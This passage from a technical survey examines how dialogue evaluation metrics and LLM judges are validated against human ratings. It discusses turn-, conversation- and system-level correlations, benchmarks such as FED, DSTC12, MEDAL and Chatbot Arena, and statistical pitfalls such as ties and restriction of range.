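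The chitchat result from the first stage has a similar weakness. DSTC10's rated responses include some from versions of BlenderBot and DialoGPT, the two chatbots in the chitchat data. Shi and colleagues also say the chitchat conversations are customer-service exchanges from the DSTC6 Twitter data, which supplied most of the first-stage training data. But the only chitchat example they print is about the Library of Alexandria, so the source of some contexts is uncertain.

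The FED data has no reference responses, so Shi and colleagues searched their training data for a response that shared distinctive words with the context, and separately asked the language model GPT-3 to write one. RADE's Pearson correlation with human ratings was 0.381 using the retrieved references and 0.343 using the generated ones, compared with 0.319 for QuantiDCE, the best competitor. The difference between RADE's two correlations could be noise.

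This makes RADE usable where nobody has written a reference, and the correlations are higher than the 0.209 that Mehri and Eskenazi reported for their own metric on FED responses. However, it is unclear how much the reference contributes. A retrieved response may fit the conversation badly, and no annotator had compared the FED candidates with the retrieved responses. If RADE still correlates well with human ratings, its scores may depend mostly on the context and the candidate. Running RADE with random references, or with none, would have tested this.

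### No result for conversations or systems

Each of the 10,112 items that Shi and colleagues call "dialogues" is a context with one rated response, and so is each of the "dialogue-level examples" in their first-stage training data. The correlations they report are therefore all at the turn level, with none for whole conversations or systems.

The new data could not have supported a useful system-level test. With only two to four systems in each domain, even a perfect ranking would be weak evidence. If the random split kept the proportions of the full data, the empathetic test set has about 375 responses from KEMP but about 30 each from MoEL and MIME. With a standard deviation of 0.9, the mean of 30 ratings has a standard error of 0.16. The systems also mostly answered different contexts, so a system could score lower just because its conversations were harder or its references stronger.

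The new data has no ratings of whole conversations either, but FED does. Shi and colleagues could have averaged RADE's scores over each of FED's 124 conversations and compared the averages with the overall ratings, as Zhang and colleagues did for other response metrics in the DynaEval paper.

Every example with anchored ratings has two scored responses to the same context, so Shi and colleagues could also have counted how often RADE and the annotators gave the higher score to the same response. This test resembles choosing between candidate replies, and differences between contexts would not affect it. RADE would need to do better than a rule that always picks the human reply.

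*ComperDial* (Wakaki, Mitsufuji and colleagues, 2024) provides the kind of data needed to test a metric properly at all three levels. It contains responses from 97 chatbots and two people, all continuing the same 15 conversations at seven points in each. Six trained annotators rated the responses and the conversations, which gave 10,395 observations at the turn level, 1,485 at the dialogue level and 99 at the system level.

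Their results show that a metric's turn-level correlation is a poor guide to its system-level correlation. UniEval, a neural metric that scores several qualities, had a Spearman correlation of 0.40 with the ratings of single responses, and BLEURT, a trained metric that compares a response with a reference, had one of 0.33. When the researchers averaged the same scores for each system, BLEURT's correlation rose to 0.87 and UniEval's to only 0.58. With 99 systems, a reversal of that size is very unlikely to be chance. RADE's lead over UniEval and BLEURT on single responses therefore doesn't show which of the three would rank chatbots best.

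Wakaki and colleagues did not run RADE on these 99 systems, and for their comparison on the USR data they copied its correlations from the original paper. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *SLIDE*, collected new ratings of 1,800 responses, a third from PersonaChat and a third from Topical-Chat. They compared their metric with UniEval, BERTScore and several others, but not with RADE. So neither study provides an independent check of RADE's results, even at the turn level.

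## Language models as judges of turns and conversations

RADE needed tens of thousands of rated responses for training. A large language model can rate a response without such training because it can follow written instructions. An LLM judge is a large language model that researchers prompt or train to rate responses or conversations. In 2023, LLM judges achieved higher correlations with the USR and FED human ratings than any earlier metric. Their correlations with human ratings have mostly been lower on conversations with newer chatbots.

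### From a prompt to a score

The simplest judge returns a single number. In their 2023 study of seven languages, Mendonça and colleagues gave gpt-3.5-turbo, a model behind ChatGPT at the time, a conversation and a response. They asked it to output only a score from 1 to 5 for how sensible the response was. To rate a whole conversation, researchers put the transcript in the prompt. *LLM-Eval* scores several qualities at once, so each item needs only one call to the model.

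Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-Eval*, noticed two problems with single numbers. A judge often gives most items the same score, such as 3, and it usually outputs whole numbers even when the prompt asks for decimals. Their method weights each possible score $s_i$ by the probability $p(s_i)$ that the model gives it:

$$\text{score}=\sum_i p(s_i)\,s_i$$

Suppose a judge gives one response a 4 with probability 0.6 and a 3 with probability 0.4. It gives another response a 4 with probability 0.6 and a 5 with probability 0.4. The most likely score is 4 for both, but the probability-weighted averages are 3.6 and 4.4. *TrustJudge* (2025) proves that, in general, taking a single score can hide differences that a weighted score preserves. GPT-4's probabilities were not available at the time, so G-Eval sampled 20 answers per item and used the frequency of each score in place of its probability.

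Researchers can also make a fine-tuned judge by training a language model further on existing ratings, but the judge may not agree with people on new material. *Eye of Judgement* (2025) compared scores from one such judge, M-Prometheus-14B, with expert ratings of Russian-language texts and found essentially no association.

### How whole-number scores change rank correlations

Whole-number scores create many ties, which can raise one rank correlation while lowering another. In an invented example, human raters rank six responses from worst to best without ties, and a judge gives them these scores.

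| Response, from worst to best | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted score | 2.8 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| Rounded score | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The six responses form 15 pairs, and the weighted scores put two of those pairs in the wrong order. Rounding the scores turns both pairs into ties, along with four pairs that were in the right order.

| Measure | Weighted scores | Rounded scores |
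|---|---|---|
| Spearman | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Kendall's $\tau_b$ | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Share of pairs in the right order | 0.87 | 0.60 |

Kendall's coefficient rises even though the rounded scores contain less information, because it penalizes a tie less than a mistake. The share of correct pairs, which Deutsch and colleagues recommend as the measure, falls sharply because the human ratings had no ties.

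G-Eval reports the same pattern when GPT-4 rated summaries. Without the probability weights, the average Spearman correlation fell from 0.514 to 0.502, while the average Kendall rose from 0.418 to 0.446. The paper warns that the higher Kendall correlation did not mean the judge was better.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that the mean of a judge's score distribution predicted preferences between two responses more accurately than the most likely score did, and attributed the difference to ties. Moving from a 9-point to a 99-point scale removed many ties for most methods, but not when the most likely score was used. In LLM-Eval, however, which used Claude v1.3, average correlations were nearly the same on a 0–100 scale as on a 0–5 scale with one decimal place.

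A judge can also give the same response different ratings. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) sampled ten ratings of each response from several judges. At least a fifth of the ratings differed from the judge's most frequent rating of the same response. The ratings also clustered near the top of the scale, which produced more ties.

### Records on USR and FED

LLM-Eval's results from May 2023 show the size of the first improvement. With Claude v1.3 as the judge and no reference responses, its turn-level Spearman correlation was 0.58 on USR's Topical-Chat ratings and 0.48 on its PersonaChat ratings, compared with 0.42 on both for the USR metric. On FED, LLM-Eval reached 0.51 for responses and 0.71 for conversations. FineD-Eval had reached about 0.65 for conversations.

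G-Eval's Spearman correlation with human ratings on Topical-Chat, averaged over four qualities, was 0.588 using GPT-4 and 0.585 using GPT-3.5. The researchers took the weaker model's similar score as a sign that the dataset was relatively easy.

Smaller trained metrics did nearly as well as language models on some qualities. On 250 English responses, gpt-3.5-turbo had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with ratings of how sensible a response was, and the best trained metric in the same study had 0.69. The gap was larger on understandability, where gpt-3.5-turbo had 0.33 compared with 0.19.

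*On the Benchmarking of LLMs for Open-Domain Dialogue Evaluation* (Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso, 2024) describes a study in which Zhang and colleagues tested 30 language models as judges of single responses and whole conversations. The models judged qualities including relevance and specificity for responses, and coherence and diversity for conversations.

In LLM-Eval's own results, Claude v1.3 reached 0.71 on FED's conversations but only 0.17 on DSTC9's with the same prompt.

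### Replies from weak, old chatbots

Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso argued that results on USR and FED are weak evidence of how well a judge can evaluate a modern chatbot. The USR replies come from small neural networks of the late 2010s, and some of the FED replies come from Mitsuku. In one FED conversation, a user says that they are chatting with clients on the internet, and the other speaker asks what service they provide. Mitsuku replies, "Is there only one?" GPT-4 rated this reply 2 out of 5 overall, but for the same context it gave 5 to a new reply by Claude 3 Haiku and 4 to one by Llama 3 70B.

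A judge can therefore score well on the old data by recognising irrelevant or badly written replies. Newer chatbots rarely make those mistakes. Their faults are more often contradictions or lapses of common sense, which the old rating questions were not designed to find.

To test this, the researchers had three members of their laboratory rate 100 conversations from SODA, a dataset of short dialogues written by GPT-3.5. The raters found no fluency problems but judged 12 conversations incoherent. With the researchers' own prompt, GPT-4 identified two of the 12 and GPT-3.5 identified one. In one conversation, a speaker plans to return to their home country and then assures their partner that the two of them won't be in different countries. The raters gave this conversation 2 out of 5, while GPT-4 gave it 5.

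On the SODA conversations, the best Spearman correlation with overall quality was 0.38 (95% interval about 0.19 to 0.54), using GPT-4 with LLM-Eval's prompt. The interval for the 0.71 on FED is about 0.60 to 0.80, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap. The comparison isn't exact, because the FED figure comes from Claude v1.3, and the SODA conversations are entirely synthetic and average only four turns.

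### The same errors, a lower correlation

A correlation can fall between two datasets even if the judge makes errors of exactly the same size on both. Suppose the true quality of conversations has a standard deviation of $s$. The judge's score is the true quality plus an independent error with standard deviation $e$, and the average human rating has an independent error with standard deviation $h$. The Pearson correlation between the two is

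$$r=\frac{s^2}{\sqrt{(s^2+e^2)(s^2+h^2)}}$$

In the table, the judge's error stays at one point throughout, and only the spread of quality changes.

| Standard deviation of true quality | Correlation with error-free human ratings | Correlation when $h$ is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| 0.7 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.37 | 0.26 |

Statisticians call this restriction of range. Narrowing the range from 1.0 to 0.4 lowers the correlation from 0.71 to 0.37, almost the same drop as from FED to SODA. Errors in the human ratings make the drop larger, because they also become larger relative to the real differences.

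Restriction of range can lower a judge's correlation with human ratings even if the judge has not become less accurate. The lower correlation is still valid. A developer comparing two fluent chatbots has to detect small differences, and an error of one point matters more in that comparison than when one chatbot produces nonsense.

A narrow range of quality cannot explain every low result, either. It could account for the whole drop in correlation from 0.71 on FED to 0.17 on DSTC9 only if quality varied about a sixth as much on DSTC9 as on FED. That seems unlikely for 11 different chatbots, so noisier ratings or a harder task probably contributed. On SODA, the judges failed to flag most of the incoherent conversations, an error unrelated to range.

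### DSTC12: ten ratings of 120 conversations

The DSTC12 competition of 2025 tested judges on conversations between people and recent chatbots. *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* reports that undergraduates chatted for roughly 15 turns and then filled in a survey about the chatbot. Competitors could use 185 earlier conversations for development. The test set contained 120 conversations from late 2024 with ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Mistral, Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R+.

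Teams had to predict ratings of each whole conversation on ten qualities: empathy, trust, skill, talent, capability, relevance, non-repetition, proactivity, curiosity and overall quality. The rules allowed only open models with fewer than 13 billion parameters, so that teams could not prompt the largest commercial models.

| Entry | Judge | Average Spearman, ignoring signs | Average Spearman, keeping signs | Overall quality |
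|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' baseline | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.168 | 0.12 | 0.377 |
| Team 1 | Small prompted models and trained encoders | 0.150 | 0.06 | 0.310 |
| Team 2 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.136 | 0.09 | 0.312 |

The baseline, a small model with a plain prompt, came first. All three entries had a negative correlation for skill, so they tended to give higher scores to chatbots the students found less skilled. The official average ignored the signs of the correlations. If it had kept them, Team 2 would have finished ahead of Team 1.

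The judges did much better on overall quality than they did on average. The baseline's 0.377 has a 95% interval of about 0.21 to 0.53, which is too wide to show that the baseline beat either team on that quality.

The baseline's prompt may have lowered some of its correlations with the students' ratings. Students rated proactivity by how well the chatbot moved the conversation between topics, but the prompt defined proactivity as anticipating the user's needs. The correlation for proactivity was −0.02. The prompt also defined skill and talent in almost the same words, although students rated them separately.

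Only six students took part in the DSTC12 test conversations, about 20 each, and they rated their own conversations. If one student rated generously, that student's scores would be higher, but no judge model could detect the reason from the transcripts. These conditions and the limit on model size make DSTC12 weak evidence about what the strongest judges can do.

### MEDAL: larger judges in six languages

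In *MEDAL*, Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso (2025) tested much larger models. They had two language models play users in Chinese, English, French, German, Portuguese and Spanish, and eight open chatbots respond. This produced about 36,000 usable conversations. GPT-4.1 labelled them all, and the researchers used its labels to choose 100 conversations per language with a balanced mix of faults and overall scores.

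Language professionals then marked whether each of the 600 conversations had any of eight faults, such as repetition or a lack of empathy, and rated its overall quality from 1 to 5. Chinese, English, French and Portuguese had two annotators each, and German and Spanish had one. The table gives the judges' Spearman correlations with the overall quality ratings. Reasoning models work through a problem in text before they answer.

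| Judges compared | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.453 | 0.475 |
| GPT-5 at two settings | 0.458 | 0.452 |
| Kimi-K2 and its Thinking version | 0.411 | 0.464 |
| Qwen3-Next and its Thinking version | 0.421 | 0.397 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash | 0.356 | 0.420 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 0.282 | 0.404 |

The 95% interval for o3, the best judge, is about 0.41 to 0.54, so the leading models are about equally good. The researchers concluded that reasoning helps, except among OpenAI's models. On overall quality, it didn't help Qwen3-Next either.

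Language-model judges recognised conversations without faults about as reliably as people did, but they often missed faults when there were any. The researchers measured fault detection with F1, which is high only if a judge flags most of the faulty conversations and few of the others. For lack of empathy and lack of common sense, even the best judges scored below 0.4. In one Chinese conversation, a user who has just got a driving licence asks for a cocktail recommendation, and the chatbot recommends drinks without warning about drink-driving. The human rating was 2 and GPT-4.1's was 5.

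The researchers' selection of conversations may have raised the correlations. In five of the six languages, GPT-4.1 gave over 80% of the original conversations the top score. Balancing the sample widened the range of quality, so the judges would probably have lower correlations on an ordinary sample. The selection also favoured faults that GPT-4.1 could detect. On the other hand, the simulated users were cooperative and seldom complained about bad replies, so the judges lacked a clue they would often have with real users.

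### Studies from 2026

Correlations in newer studies range from weak to very strong and depend heavily on the choice of judge. *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* (March 2026) compared three judges with five doctoral students, who rated conversations from 1 to 10. The judges' Spearman correlations were as follows.

| Judge | Consistency | Collaborativeness |
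|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.22 | 0.18 |

GPT-5.1 Instant, the newest of the three models, performed much worse than o4-mini. A developer who replaces a judge with a newer model therefore has to repeat the validation.

*MultiTalk* (September 2026), which evaluates speech models in conversations with several people, reports the highest figures. Scores from its judge Gemma-4-31B had Spearman correlations of 0.85 to 0.89 with human ratings on three groups of qualities, and scores from Qwen3.5-27B had correlations of 0.73 to 0.77. The human ratings covered 100 samples, 20 from each of five speech models. The correlations pool samples from all five models, so differences in quality between the models may have raised them.

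*Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue* (2026) also reports very high correlations between human and language-model ratings. It calls the two kinds of evaluation statistically indistinguishable because Williams' test found no significant differences between correlations, but a nonsignificant result doesn't show that the correlations are equal.

As with older metrics, a judge with low correlations for single conversations may still rank chatbots well.

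### Whether judges have already seen the ratings

The USR and FED ratings have been public since 2020, so a language model's training data may include the conversations and their scores. The model could then reproduce some ratings from memory, and its correlation with human ratings would overstate how well it judges new conversations. Mendonça and colleagues cite this risk in MEDAL as one reason to replace fixed public datasets.

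The evidence that leakage produced the early records is circumstantial. DSTC9's ratings were also in use by 2021, two years before Claude v1.3 reached a correlation of only 0.17 on them, so earlier publication doesn't guarantee a high correlation. The lower results on SODA could reflect either the absence of leakage, since its human ratings were new, or restriction of range, since its conversations came from a better language model.

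Collecting and rating new conversations with the old chatbots would distinguish between the two explanations. The range of quality would stay about the same, but no judge could have been trained on the new scores. If a judge's correlation stayed near 0.71, leakage would be an unlikely cause of the original result.

Another approach is to make new test data regularly. MEDAL's software can generate new conversations on demand, and *RankJudge* (2026) also generates synthetic multi-turn conversations for testing judges. People still have to rate MEDAL's conversations, which limits how often researchers can replace them. The DSTC12 organisers hid the test leaderboard until the competition ended and allowed each team five submissions. They have since released the data, so it protects less against leakage in judges trained later.

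Deliberately training on public ratings causes a similar problem. Team 1 trained one of its DSTC12 systems on the FED and ConTurE ratings, so neither dataset is an independent test of that system.

### When people disagree about subtle qualities

Empathy and coherence are partly matters of opinion, so a low correlation may reflect disagreement among the raters more than poor judgment by the model. Some results support this. In *Play Favorites* (2025), scores from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet correlated more strongly with human ratings on qualities where people agreed more, such as completeness and helpfulness. *SocialPersona* (2026) compared GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.7-Max with three annotators on 30 responses. Both the annotators and the models agreed least on coverage, or whether a response really engages with the user's interests.

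For overall quality in MEDAL, Krippendorff's alpha between the two annotators ranged from 0.26 in Chinese to 0.47 in English. If these values approximate the correlation between two raters, a perfect judge's correlation with the average of their ratings would be only about 0.64 to 0.80. The best judge's 0.475 is well below that range, but the gap is smaller than it would be if the maximum were 1.

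Disagreement among annotators explains much less about the faults that judges miss. MEDAL's annotators agreed more on lack of empathy (alpha of 0.39 to 0.54) and lack of common sense (0.42 to 0.66) than on repetition (0.28 to 0.40). Yet the judges came close to human performance on repetition and did worst on empathy and common sense. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) found a similar mismatch in emotionally and ethically sensitive conversations. Its human raters were reliable on all four qualities they rated, but GPT-4o's Spearman correlation with their ratings of ethical guidance was only 0.34.

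Correlation with human ratings counts a judge's disagreement as error, even when the judge has used a relevant fact that the raters missed. In one SODA conversation, a speaker wants to patent a catalytic converter they have invented. A judge gave the conversation a lower score because catalytic converters already exist, which the raters had not taken into account.

Raters still disagree when they compare two conversations directly. *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) had two people and two judges, Gemma 4 and GPT-5-mini, choose the more satisfying conversation in each of 175 pairs. The two people agreed with each other 47% of the time and with the judges 59% of the time. The people called a tie in 22% of comparisons, Gemma 4 in 0.6% and GPT-5-mini in 7.4%. Each judge rejected an answer that both people had given in only seven or eight pairs.

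More concrete questions can make a judge easier to validate. *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* (2026) studied practice consultations for medical students. Pairs of raters showed almost no agreement on the naturalness, fluency or coherence of 12 conversations, so those ratings could not be used to validate a judge. On a checklist of what the student should do, GPT-4o-mini's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.33 with human scores over 67 recorded conversations. When the researchers kept only exercises that involved a patient and no documents to analyse, the correlation rose to 0.82.

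## Agreement with human rankings of dozens of chatbots

Most of the system-level correlations described so far come from a handful of systems, too few to rule out chance. Since 2023, visitors to the public website Chatbot Arena have voted on pairs of chatbot replies, and the site uses their votes to rank dozens of models. Researchers now use that ranking to test language-model judges.

### Claims from closely related systems

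In 2020, Adiwardana and colleagues reported a strong correlation between human ratings of Meena and its perplexity, a standard measure of how well a language model predicts text. For a text of $N$ words,

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln P(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

A model that gave every word a probability of 0.1 would have a perplexity of 10, and better models have lower perplexities. Versions of Meena with lower perplexity got higher ratings for making sense and being specific, both in live chats and in replies to fixed contexts. The strength of the relationship surprised the researchers.

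Every point in that correlation was a version of the same model. Perplexity cannot distinguish chatbots that use the same network but select words from its predictions differently. The best Meena network scored 72% on the average of the two labels. Tuning its decoding and filtering its replies raised the finished chatbot's score to 79% without changing the network's perplexity. Perplexity also cannot be calculated for Mitsuku, because its hand-written rules assign no probabilities to words.

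In *Approximating Interactive Human Evaluation with Self-Play for Open-Domain Dialog Systems*, Ghandeharioun, Shen and colleagues (2019) had each chatbot talk to itself. They combined measures such as sentiment and coherence over the resulting conversation into a score that had a Pearson correlation above 0.7 with human ratings. This method works for any chatbot, but a chatbot talking to itself may not make the mistakes it makes with people.

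### Whether the human ranking repeats

A metric can be expected to match a human ranking only if the ranking would come out much the same when people rated the systems again. In *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*, Ji, Graham and colleagues (2022) tested whether rankings are repeatable in this way, using ten chatbots made from five models with and without an assigned persona. Each crowd worker talked to five of them and to a sixth chatbot that gave random, garbled replies. After each conversation, the worker rated it from 0 to 100 on seven statements, such as whether it was fun and whether the chatbot stayed on topic. The researchers excluded workers who did not rate the garbled chatbot significantly lower than the others. They also rescaled each remaining worker's ratings to cancel out differences between harsh and lenient raters.

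They then repeated the study. After quality control, the first run had 1,075 conversations and the second had 838. The ten overall scores correlated at 0.969 between the runs, with a 95% interval of about 0.87 to 0.99. A perfect metric could therefore correlate with the scores from one run at about √0.969, or 0.98, so noise in the human scores is a poor explanation for a low correlation.

A gap between good and poor systems accounts for much of this stability. In the first run, six chatbots scored between 0.17 and 0.53 on the rescaled ratings and the other four between −0.24 and −0.09. Group membership alone correlates at 0.92 with the scores. The order within each group was less stable. In a third run, the researchers set the topic instead of letting workers choose it. The Pearson correlation with the first run was 0.984, but four of the 45 pairs of chatbots changed order, all within a group,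 which gives a Kendall correlation of 0.82.

Ji and colleagues also compared the human scores from the first run with several automatic metrics, including GLEU (a variant of BLEU) and two versions of FED that use different sizes of DialoGPT.

| Metric | Pearson correlation over ten chatbots |
|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | −0.88 |
| GLEU | −0.82 |
| ROUGE-L | −0.80 |
| BLEU-1 | −0.71 |
| METEOR | −0.32 |
| USR | −0.23 |
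| FED, large | 0.53 |
| FED, medium | 0.59 |

With ten systems, a correlation must be beyond ±0.63 to be significant at the 5% level. Four word-overlap metrics have significant negative correlations with human ratings, and neither version of FED has a significant positive one. Live conversations have no references, so the researchers computed word overlap on a separate test set. This may have weakened the correlations but would not by itself make them negative. A possible cause is that the three chatbots people liked best select replies written by people, which may share fewer words with a reference than the bland sentences that weaker models generate.

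The organisers of ConvAI2, an earlier competition, used automatic metrics to choose which chatbots people would assess. Ji and colleagues warn that this kind of filter can eliminate the best system before anyone talks to it.

### How votes become a ranking

On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a request, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer or declares a tie. As Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025), in *The Progress Illusion*, explain, the site converts these votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each chatbot $i$ a score $S_i$ such that

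$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\frac{e^{S_i}}{e^{S_i}+e^{S_j}}$$

If chatbot A beats B in 75% of votes, the gap between their scores is ln 3, or 1.10. If B beats C in 60% of votes, the gap between them is ln 1.5, or 0.41. The gaps add up to ln 4.5, or 1.50, so the model predicts that A would beat C 82% of the time, even if nobody had compared them. The site can therefore rank dozens of chatbots without collecting many votes on every pair. However, each chatbot gets a single position, although it may be better at some requests than others.

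Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* that draws also change both chatbots' ratings. A common method counts a draw as half a win for each side.

The Arena ranking mostly reflects preferences between single replies. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, analysed a public release of Arena votes from April to July 2025. Of the 135,472 comparisons left after basic cleaning, 116,307 (86%) had only one turn. The ranking may therefore not show which chatbots are better over a whole conversation. In the FED ratings, Meena scored higher than people on single responses but lower on whole conversations.

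The votes have other problems as a standard. According to The Decoder, a 2025 study by Singh and colleagues found that the site showed models from Google and OpenAI far more often than others and removed 205 of 243 models without explanation. Removing a model can affect a Bradley–Terry ranking because other models' scores may depend on comparisons with it. The site's operators rejected the study's conclusions.

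Developers of automatic benchmarks still use the Arena ranking to validate them. In AlpacaEval, a language model compares a chatbot's replies to 805 requests with those of a fixed reference model, and the score is the share of comparisons the chatbot wins. A length-controlled version from 2024 corrects for judges' preference for long replies. Its developers reported a Spearman correlation of 0.98 with the Arena ranking. The reported Pearson correlations for two other 2024 benchmarks, WildBench and Arena-Hard, were 0.95 and 0.91. Xu and colleagues instead computed Kendall correlations, which were 0.87 for length-controlled AlpacaEval, 0.82 for WildBench and 0.77 for Arena-Hard. Kendall's coefficient is usually lower than the other two on the same data, so these lower figures don't mean that the benchmarks had become worse.

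### Forty-eight judges ranking 63 systems

*JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) tested how well 48 judges rank systems. The judges scored replies from 63 systems to the 500 difficult requests in Arena-Hard, which produced 1.5 million scores. Eight of the judges were reward models, which are networks trained to give a reply a single quality score. The other 40 were ten language models, each used with four prompts. The first prompt asked for a number from 0 to 100, and the second for a label from "very bad" to "very good". The third asked whether the reply was good and used the probability of a "yes" as the score, and the fourth asked for a comparison with a reply from GPT-4.

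The researchers combined each judge's scores into a ranking and compared it with Arena votes on difficult English requests, which covered 59 of the systems. Qwen2.5-72B with verbal labels produced the closest match, with a Kendall correlation of 0.83 (95% interval about 0.77 to 0.88). A reward model with only 8 billion parameters reached 0.82. Each figure is the model's best result across several prompts and ways of combining scores, so it slightly overstates the agreement.

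The choice of prompt mattered almost as much as the choice of language model. The average correlation was 0.75 for numbers, 0.74 for labels, 0.71 for comparisons with GPT-4 and 0.68 for "yes" probabilities. It made no significant difference whether the researchers averaged the scores, counted wins or fitted a Bradley–Terry model.

Judges and voters evaluated replies to different requests, because the vote data did not include the requests or replies. Gera and colleagues assumed that the two sets of requests were similar enough, but differences between them may explain some of the disagreement between judges and voters.

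Gera and colleagues found that the judges best at picking the better of two replies, as measured by the RewardBench test, did not always produce the best rankings of chatbots. The comparison is rough, since the prompts differed slightly and some reward models may be overfitted to RewardBench. But there is also a mathematical reason to expect accuracy on single replies to be an imperfect guide to ranking.

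An automatic judge can agree with people more often on individual replies and still rank systems less accurately. Suppose people prefer system A's reply to system B's on 55 of 100 requests. One judge agrees with people 70% of the time and errs at the same rate whichever system people prefer. It picks A on 0.7 × 55 + 0.3 × 45 = 52 requests, so it ranks A first, as people do. A second judge agrees with people 90% of the time, but all ten of its errors favour B, so it picks A on 45 requests and ranks B first.

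To measure this kind of bias, Gera and colleagues calculated each system's win rate against every other system, once from the judge's scores and once from the human votes. The bias towards system $a$ is the average difference over its opponents $b$:

$$B_a=\operatorname*{mean}_b\left[\text{WR}_{\text{judge}}(a,b)-\text{WR}_{\text{human}}(a,b)\right]$$

Many judges had the same biases. Most of them strongly favoured the model Athene-70B, and often ranked it first. GPT-4-0613 was 27th in the human ranking, but its median rank among the judges was 38th. Some language models favoured their own replies, though not consistently across prompts.

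Some judges also exaggerated differences between systems. When voters preferred the stronger system about 80% of the time, Llama 3.1 405B tended to prefer it more than 90% of the time. Exaggeration can be useful because it makes the better system easier to identify from a few replies, and judges that exaggerated more tended to rank systems better (correlation 0.55). After the researchers corrected for exaggeration, judges whose bias varied more from system to system tended to produce worse rankings (correlation −0.56).

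### Why closely matched systems are harder

A ranking of dozens of systems contains many pairs that are easy to order. If a metric's error in comparing two systems is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point, it will order them correctly 98% of the time when they are really 2 points apart, but only 54% of the time when they are 0.1 points apart. A wide spread of system quality therefore raises the correlation, just as a wide spread of conversation quality does.

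Deutsch and colleagues measured this effect for summarisation in 2022. They surveyed recent papers and found that new summarisers typically improved on earlier ones by about 0.5 ROUGE-1 points. They then recomputed ROUGE-1's Kendall correlation with human judgements using only pairs of systems whose scores differed by less than that amount. The correlation fell from 0.45 to 0.08 on one dataset and from 0.73 to zero on the other. BERTScore did better, but on the first dataset its correlation fell from 0.77 for all pairs to 0.42 for the fifth of pairs with the closest scores.

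These estimates are uncertain. The 16 systems in the first dataset form 120 pairs, and only about 24 of those pairs were within 0.5 points. A Kendall correlation of 0.08 over 24 pairs means that 13 were in the right order and 11 in the wrong one. The human ranking is also least reliable for systems of similar quality, so some of the metric's apparent errors may be errors in the ratings. Deutsch and colleagues recommend collecting more human comparisons of closely matched systems.

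Xu and colleagues applied the same method to automatic benchmarks for chatbots. Papers that use AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard or MixEval typically report improvements of about 2 points. The table gives Kendall correlations with the Arena ranking for all pairs of chatbots, and for pairs whose benchmark scores differ by less than 10, 5 or 2 points.

| Benchmark | All pairs | Under 10 points | Under 5 points | Under 2 points |
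|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| AlpacaEval, without length control | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| MixEval | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.21 |

Length control improved AlpacaEval's correlation over all pairs but lowered it in the other three columns. The differences may be noise, but they show why a developer comparing similar chatbots shouldn't choose a benchmark by its overall correlation.

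Part of the problem comes from comparing every chatbot with the same reference model. If the reference is far better than two weak chatbots, both lose nearly every comparison, and their scores hardly differ. Xu and colleagues found the same effect in human votes. For each of ten reference models, they ranked chatbots using only the votes on comparisons with that model. These rankings had Kendall correlations of only 0.40 to 0.58 with the ranking from all votes. Noise from using fewer votes can't fully explain this, because the lowest correlation came from the reference with the most votes, GPT-4-1106-preview, which is also AlpacaEval's reference.

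WildBench averages comparisons with three references of different strength. For pairs of chatbots less than 2 points apart, its correlation with the Arena ranking was 0.46, compared with −0.33, 0.00 and −0.43 for the three references separately. But averaging needs three times as many comparisons as using one reference. When Xu and colleagues divided AlpacaEval's usual number of comparisons among several references, the results did not consistently improve.

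### Pairwise accuracy and other alternatives

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs of systems for which a metric and people agree on the better one. Without ties, it is a simple conversion of Kendall's correlation:

$$\text{pairwise accuracy}=\frac{1+\tau}{2}$$

Length-controlled AlpacaEval's correlation of 0.87 means that it orders about 93% of all pairs of chatbots as voters do. For pairs less than 2 points apart, the correlation is 0.20, which means that it orders 60% as voters do, compared with 50% for guessing. Developers can read these percentages as the chance that people would agree with the benchmark's ranking of a pair.

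Easy pairs can inflate pairwise accuracy, just as they can inflate Kendall's correlation. One remedy is to report accuracy separately for different gaps in the metric's score, so developers can see how far to trust an improvement of a given size. Another is to count only pairs where the human preference is statistically significant. This avoids penalising a metric for pairs that people cannot separate either, but it also removes some of the closest comparisons.

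In a 2022 workshop report, Mehri and colleagues proposed having people rank replies to the same context, using those comparisons to rank whole chatbots, and checking whether a metric reproduces the ranking. JuStRank later took a similar approach. They also noted that a low correlation doesn't prove a metric is bad, because the metric and the raters may be measuring different qualities. People may also disagree because their tastes differ, so they suggested metrics that predict one person's preferences instead of an average.

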